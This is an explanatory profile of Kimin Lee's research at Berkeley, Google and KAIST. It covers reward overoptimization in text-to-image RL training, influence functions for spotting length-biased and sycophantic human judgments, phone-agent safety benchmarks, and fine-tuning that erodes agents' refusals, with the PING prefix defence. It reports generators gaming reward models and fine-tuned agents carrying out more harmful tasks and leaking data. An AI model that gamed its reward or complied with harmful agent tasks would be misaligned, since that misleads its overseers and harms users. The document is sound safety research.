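A model trained on a single prompt is of little practical use, though. When the team trained one model on 183 prompts, the average score rose from 0.13 to 0.58 with no loss on an automatic measure of visual appeal, but this test did not include the weighted method. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) provided better evidence that RL works across many prompts. They had independently developed a similar method, DDPO, at the same time, and trained with it on up to 398 prompts at once. DDPO beat even repeated rounds of weighted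 training, while Lee's February method used only one round.

### Reward overoptimization

A reward model only approximates human judgment. If a generator is trained too heavily to raise the model's score, the score keeps rising while the images look worse to people. Researchers call this reward overoptimization, or reward hacking. DPOK's penalty limits it by keeping the generator close to its original version. After moving to KAIST, Lee worked on improving the score itself.

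In *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) first measured how often reward models disagree with people. Kyuyoung Kim of KAIST led the work, with co-authors including Shin, Ghavamzadeh and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham of Google DeepMind. They collected 27,500 images for 550 prompts, and three people judged whether each image matched its prompt. The table gives each reward model's AUROC, here the percentage chance that a good image scores higher than a bad one for the same prompt.

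| Reward model | Varied prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.1 | 59.5 | 71.7 |
| BLIP-2 | 68.3 | 56.5 | 61.3 |
| ImageReward | 76.1 | 65.7 | 77.4 |
| PickScore | 74.7 | 73.1 | 78.5 |
| TextNorm (the new method) | 78.8 | 80.7 | 84.4 |

ImageReward and PickScore were trained on large collections of human preferences but still made many mistakes, especially in counting. Such mistakes matter more the harder one optimises for a high score. When the team used BLIP-2 to choose the best of 16, 64 and 256 images, the chosen images got worse as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more images that BLIP-2 wrongly rates highly.

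TextNorm asks whether an image fits its prompt better than it fits altered versions of the prompt:

score = exp(r₀/τ) / (exp(r₀/τ) + exp(r₁/τ) + … + exp(r_m/τ))

Here r₀ is the reward for the image with the real prompt, r₁ to r_m are the rewards for the same image with m altered prompts, and τ controls how much small differences between rewards matter. This is the softmax function again, and the idea resembles the false-prompt exercise of 2023. The altered prompts can come from simple rules for counting tasks and from a language model for more complex ones.

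The team's example compared the prompt "a deer and an orange" with four altered versions. ImageReward gave one image 0.377 for the real prompt but 1.097 for "a deer". With τ set to 1 for illustration, that image's TextNorm score is 0.20, the same as an even split among the five prompts. Another image got 1.750 for the real prompt and lower scores for the four altered versions, so its TextNorm score is 0.36.

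The results in the table also depend on combining ImageReward with PickScore. For two of the three prompt sets, the method subtracts a penalty when the two models disagree, whereas RUNE adds a bonus for disagreement. Averaged over all prompts, using altered prompts alone raised PickScore's result only from 76.4% to 78.0%, and adding the second reward model raised it to 82.2%. Choosing the altered prompts at random lowered it to 64.1%. The team also tuned TextNorm's settings on this benchmark, which probably inflates the figures somewhat.

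Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with each reward. With the weighted method, TextNorm's images won about twice as many comparisons on matching the prompt as they lost, and image quality was similar. With DDPO, the gain in matching was larger, but image quality fell. The researchers suspected this was because their annotators had mainly judged how well the images matched the prompt, the same problem as in 2023. The formula may also contribute, because a flaw that lowers the reward equally for all versions of the prompt cancels out and doesn't affect the score.

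### Feedback training in 2025 and 2026

The generators in these experiments are now old, but later methods kept much of DPOK's design. *Flow-GRPO*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), applies RL to flow matching models, the successors of diffusion models. Flow matching models normally add no randomness while turning noise into an image, so Flow-GRPO adds it back to let the generator try different actions. The method generates a group of 24 images per prompt and adjusts each image's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. In a group of three with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the adjusted rewards would be about −1.2, 0 and 1.2.

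On GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95%. Version 1.5, which Lee's team had used, scores 43%. The reward came from an object detector and fixed rules, with no human feedback. If a prompt specifies four dogs and the image has three, the counting reward is 0.75. The same detector produced the test scores, which makes the 95% less impressive, but some of the improvement carried over to larger counts. A model trained on two to four objects drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. For broader human preferences, the researchers used PickScore as the reward.

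Liu and colleagues also tested the two ideas from Lee's Google period. Reward-weighted training did not improve over time, even with fresh images. The KL penalty helped preserve image quality. The model reached 95% on GenEval with or without it, but an automatic image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. When PickScore was the reward, removing the penalty made images for the same prompt nearly identical.

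Flow-GRPO has since become a common starting point in published research, though makers of commercial generators may train theirs differently. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026) uses it with the generator's own confidence as the reward. *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learned faster than Flow-GRPO from a reward model of human preferences and also improved on five measures not used in training. Overoptimization persists despite these advances. *PAST* (2026) adds rewards during the denoising steps to reduce it, but still describes the problem as unresolved.

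## Faculty post at KAIST: the research group and the safety of AI agents

Lee's group at KAIST, Rise Lab, still works on image generators and robots. Its newer subject is the safety of agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser or a phone. KAIST's undated staff page doesn't mention this subject. It lists Lee's research areas as RLHF, RL without a set reward, and ways of representing what an RL agent observes.

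### Students and partners

The students' own pages give a partial list of the group's members around January 2026. Taywon Min, a graduate student since March 2025, works on AI alignment and safety, and in January 2026 joined MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Dongyoon Hahm, an undergraduate, has interned in the group since January 2024 and works on making agents safe. Juyong Lee, Haeone Lee, June Suk Choi and Woogyeol Jin are also regular co-authors.

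Kimin Lee still works closely with Jinwoo Shin's group. He and Shin jointly supervise the doctoral students Junsu Kim and Changyeon Kim, who both work on robots. Kyungmin Lee, one of Shin's doctoral students, has worked with Kimin Lee on image generators. Their joint papers include *DiffusionGuard* (2025), a defence against malicious image editing with diffusion models.

Collaborators outside KAIST include Yongchan Kwon of Columbia University and W. Bradley Knox, who each co-authored one of the studies below. Junsu Kim has been a visiting student with Sergey Levine at Berkeley, and Changyeon Kim with Yuke Zhu at the University of Texas at Austin. Hahm and Juyong Lee contributed to the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a large collaboration on testing agents whose authors include Percy Liang and Arvind Narayanan.

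### Tracing a reward model's errors to human judgments

In earlier work on reward overoptimization, Lee tried to correct the scores that a reward model gives. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for the human judgments that had misled the model. Each judgment is a person's choice between a language model's two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns from these choices through the preference formula used at Berkeley.

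An influence function estimates how a reward model would change if one judgment had counted for slightly more or less. The direct way to find out would be to retrain the model once for every judgment, which is impractical with thousands of them. The influence function uses calculus instead. It also needs a validation set, a small collection of judgments that the researchers trust:

influence of judgment d = −∇L(validation)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(d)

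- ∇ℓ(d) is the gradient of the loss on judgment d, meaning how that loss changes as each of the model's weights changes.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves. Its inverse converts the pull of one judgment into a shift in the weights.
- ∇L(validation) converts that shift into a change in the loss on the validation set.

A positive result means that giving the judgment more weight would make the model worse at predicting the trusted judgments.

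Suppose a reward model has one weight, θ, and the reward for an answer is θ times its length in hundreds of words. Each training judgment compares two answers that differ by 100 words. Half favour the longer answer and half the shorter, so training gives θ = 0. The validation set holds one judgment, which favours the shorter answer. At θ = 0, the gradient for a training judgment that favours the longer answer is −0.5, the validation gradient is 0.5, and the curvature is 0.25. The influence is −0.5 × (1/0.25) × (−0.5) = 1, so such a judgment is harmful. For a training judgment that favours the shorter answer, the influence is −1.

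A real reward model has too many weights for researchers to calculate the Hessian directly, so Min and colleagues used an approximation that Kwon had helped develop. They also compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 judgments, the compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation took another 92 seconds. The approximation without compression took 28.8 hours.

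The team first tested the method on errors it had planted in 15,000 judgments from a public collection by the AI company Anthropic. In one experiment, it flipped 6.56% of the judgments to imitate a bias towards longer answers. In the other, it flipped 4.17% to imitate a bias towards sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with the user. The validation sets contained 2,629 judgments favouring short, helpful answers and 171 favouring helpful answers without flattery.

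The influence method scored an AUROC of 0.80 for length bias and 0.71 for sycophancy, where guessing gives 0.5. Other score-based detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance from Lee's doctoral work, reached about 0.6. That distance detects judgments that look unusual, but a biased judgment may involve ordinary answers. The influence method also caught more of the planted errors than GPT-4o did at the same false-alarm rate.

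Min and colleagues then searched Anthropic's original labels for length bias. Human reviewers examined the 100 judgments with the most harmful influence scores and 100 chosen at random:

| Reviewers' verdict on the original label | Most harmful 100 | Random 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 47 | 13 |
| Correct | 38 | 69 |
| Tie | 15 | 18 |

The flagged judgments were wrong more than three times as often, so the method would save a reviewer a lot of time. But 38 of the flagged labels were correct, so flipping them all automatically would be risky. The method also depends heavily on the validation set. As few as 50 trusted judgments were enough if they resembled the training data, but judgments from a different collection lowered the AUROC to 0.62.

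A second experiment used simulated labellers to test whether influence scores could teach a non-expert to judge more like an expert. The expert, Alice, rated answers by a weighted sum of four scores, with weights of 1.04 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. The non-expert, Bob, used different weights. For example, if two answers were equally coherent and complex, but one scored 4 for correctness and 2 for verbosity while the other scored 3 for correctness and 4 for verbosity, Alice would prefer the first. Bob would prefer the second if his weights matched hers except for a weight of +1 on verbosity.

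Bob labelled 8,218 pairs of answers and Alice labelled 432. The team calculated which of Bob's judgments improved a reward model's predictions of Alice's choices and which harmed them, then used a simple classifier to adjust Bob's weights. Across five versions of Bob, agreement with Alice rose by an average of 15.8 percentage points, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2. The same procedure with Mahalanobis distances made Bob's judgments worse.

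It is uncertain whether real labellers would improve as much. Alice and Bob saw the same four scores for every answer and differed only in how they weighed them, but a real non-expert might miss a factual error. Min and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people are unlikely to revise their approach based on thousands of influence scores.

The group has since applied the method to robots. *Quality over Quantity* uses influence functions to select demonstrations, the recorded examples from which a robot learns a task. The study, by Haeone Lee, Min, Junsu Kim, Fangchen Liu, Lerrel Pinto and Kimin Lee, was under review in early 2026. Clumsy demonstrations can harm a robot's training much as biased judgments harm a reward model's. Changyeon Kim works on the next stage, using RL to improve large pre-trained robot models through practice on new tasks. Kimin Lee's earlier robot work includes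 *Multi-View Masked World Models for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023), written with Younggyo Seo, Junsu Kim, Stephen James, Shin and Abbeel.

### Testing agents on phones

Agents raise a different safety problem from chatbots, because an agent can send a message or move money by mistake. Lee's group first built B-MoCA, a benchmark of how well agents control phones set up in different ways. *MobileSafetyBench* (2024), by Juyong Lee, Hahm, Choi, Knox and Kimin Lee, added tests of agents' safety.

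The benchmark runs on Android emulators, programs that imitate a phone, so any damage an agent does stays inside the emulator and affects no one. Its tasks come from everyday uses such as social media and banking. The agent works through each task step by step, and the benchmark assesses both its helpfulness and safety.

Safety here covers both misuse, in which the user asks for something harmful, such as a threatening post, and harmful side effects of innocent requests. For instance, an agent asked to forward a message might pass on a password in it. The safe action depends on the task and the state of the phone, so the researchers wrote varied scenarios. An automatic evaluator checks system information from the emulator, so it can judge what the agent did to the phone regardless of what the agent wrote about its intentions.

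Newer tests confirm the value of measuring helpfulness and safety separately. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes tests by South Korea's AI Safety Institute on three models:

| Model | Correctness | Safety | Safety could not be assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.2% | 83.8% | – |
| B | 84.5% | 91.2% | – |
| C | 74.2% | 80.2% | 19.1% |

Model A was the most capable but not the safest. In one scenario it did everything correctly but scored only 58.3% for safety. The last column matters because an agent that fails early never reaches the step where it could leak data, and counting that run as safe would give the agent a better safety score for failing.

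Even so, the agents' overall success rates were lower than these percentages, with only 15% to 35% of runs meeting every criterion for both correctness and safety. An agent that meets each of ten independent criteria 88% of the time would meet all ten in about 28% of runs.

MobileSafetyBench is now one of many such tests. *OS-SPEAR* (2026), a toolkit for testing agents that operate phones and computers, cites later ones such as OS-Harm, which covers computer use.

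### Causal influence prompting

The group next tried to make agents safer without retraining them. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), Hahm, Jin, Choi, Sungsoo Ahn and Kimin Lee gave agents a causal influence diagram, a chart with arrows from decisions to their consequences. If a user asks an agent to free up space on a computer, the diagram might have arrows from "delete files" to both "more space" and "a program stops working". An agent that looks only at the instruction may miss that deleting files could break a program.

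The method draws a first diagram from the task description, uses it to guide the agent's actions, and revises it as the agent sees what happens. Revision is important because the first diagram may omit a danger. If the agent later finds that a folder contains system files, the new diagram can include the damage from deleting them.

The method made agents safer when they ran code and when they controlled phones. But its protection depends on the quality of the diagram, because agents get no warning of a consequence the diagram omits.

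### When harmless training makes agents less safe

Developers usually make an agent by fine-tuning a language model on examples of completed tasks. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, asked whether this weakens a model's safety training even when all the examples are harmless. They fine-tuned three open models on web tasks, and the same three plus two commercial models on coding tasks. They then measured how many harmless tasks each model completed, how many harmful tasks it completed, and how many harmful tasks it refused. The percentages before and after fine-tuning were:

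| Model and domain | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 22.6 → 72.6 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
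| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 70.2 → 85.5 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning. Some of this increase reflects skill, since an agent has to be able to operate a website before it can misuse it. Refusals are better evidence of a change in willingness, and they fell sharply for Llama in both domains and for Gemini. But the paper's claim that fine-tuning consistently reduced refusals is too strong. On the web tasks, Qwen refused 2 of 63 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 8 after, while the number it completed rose from 9 to 36. GPT-4o mini's refusals hardly changed.

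The proposed remedy builds on how models word their refusals. In the original Llama model, every refusal on the web tasks began with "I cannot". When the team forced the fine-tuned model to begin each response with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web requests, but its success rate fell from 22.4% to 10.3% on harmless web tasks and from 84.3% to 46.8% on harmless coding tasks.

Prefix Injection Guard, or PING, searches for a better opening for the agent's responses. In each of 20 rounds, a language model proposes five openings, and PING tests each on a few harmless and harmful tasks. An opening's score is the share of harmless tasks completed plus the share of harmful tasks refused. The best openings so far serve as examples for the next round if their scores are high enough. PING then places the best of the 100 candidates at the start of every response.

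On average, PING raised the refusal rate for harmful requests by 68.3 percentage points for web agents and 44.6 for coding agents, while success on harmless tasks fell by only 1.8 points in each domain. Llama's web agent refused 79.4% of harmful requests with an optimised opening, but only 14.3% when text optimised in the same way was added to the end of the user's request.

To find out why, Hahm and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity, to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In fine-tuned agents, the probe still gave high readings at words such as "hacking tools", but low readings where the response begins. PING raised the readings there. This suggests that the fine-tuned agents could still detect harmful requests, but that detection was less likely to lead to refusal.

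The results vary between agents. With PING, Llama's coding agent refused only 35.6% of harmful tasks, and adding WildGuard, a separate model that screens requests, raised this to 39.1%. Gemini's coding agent refused 69.5% with PING and 80.8% with both. PING also leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged, so anyone who runs an open model can remove the opening it adds. A later version of the paper, *Mitigating Unintentional Misalignment of LLM Agents via Prefix Injection Guard*, was accepted at the AAAI conference in 2026.

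Later work suggests that changing the fine-tuning itself could help. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code, and found that they learned the coding task before the harmful behaviour appeared. Stopping early could therefore keep the skill without the harm. The researchers couldn't inspect intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but reducing each training update to 3% of its usual size removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Insecure code is more obviously bad training data than the harmless tasks in the KAIST study, so early stopping may not work as well for ordinary agents. Measuring refusals at several points during fine-tuning would be an easy way to test this.

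*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) supports the KAIST finding more directly. The researchers instructed a language model to write examples of an agent at work that included harmful actions, then removed those actions. Models fine-tuned on the remaining examples still became misaligned. When the instructions asked for no harmful actions, the result depended on which model had written the examples. Developers therefore can't establish that a dataset is safe just by checking each action in it. All the fine-tuned models, including those trained on harmless data, also did worse on four general safety tests but no worse on a test of general knowledge, so a developer who measured only ability would have missed the decline in safety.

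Another KAIST team, led by Changick Kim, works on the same problem in models customised with a company's or a person's own documents. According to KAIST's *Professor Changick Kim's Team Develops Key Technology to Make Personalized AI Safer*, the team's method makes these models safer while preserving the benefits of customisation.

### Public statements

Lee's only known public statement on AI safety dates from September 2024, when Coxwave announced Lee's appointment as an adviser. The Asia Business Daily quoted Lee as saying that discussion of AI safety was becoming more active, and that Coxwave appealed to Lee because it aimed both to conduct research and to apply it to products. Lee hoped to help "so that all companies and consumers can use AI products with confidence".

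The quotation comes from a company announcement meant partly to promote Coxwave. The company said it would apply Lee's research on human feedback to its product, Align AI, to identify risks and misuse and fix weaknesses in AI models. In January 2026, Wowtale (2026), which covers Korean start-ups, reported that Coxwave had raised another $4.8 million and was entering the market for checking AI agents, a subject much closer to Lee's recent research. The report does not establish whether Lee was still an adviser.

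Lee is not known to have discussed catastrophic AI risk or AI regulation in any interview, talk or signed letter in Korean or English.
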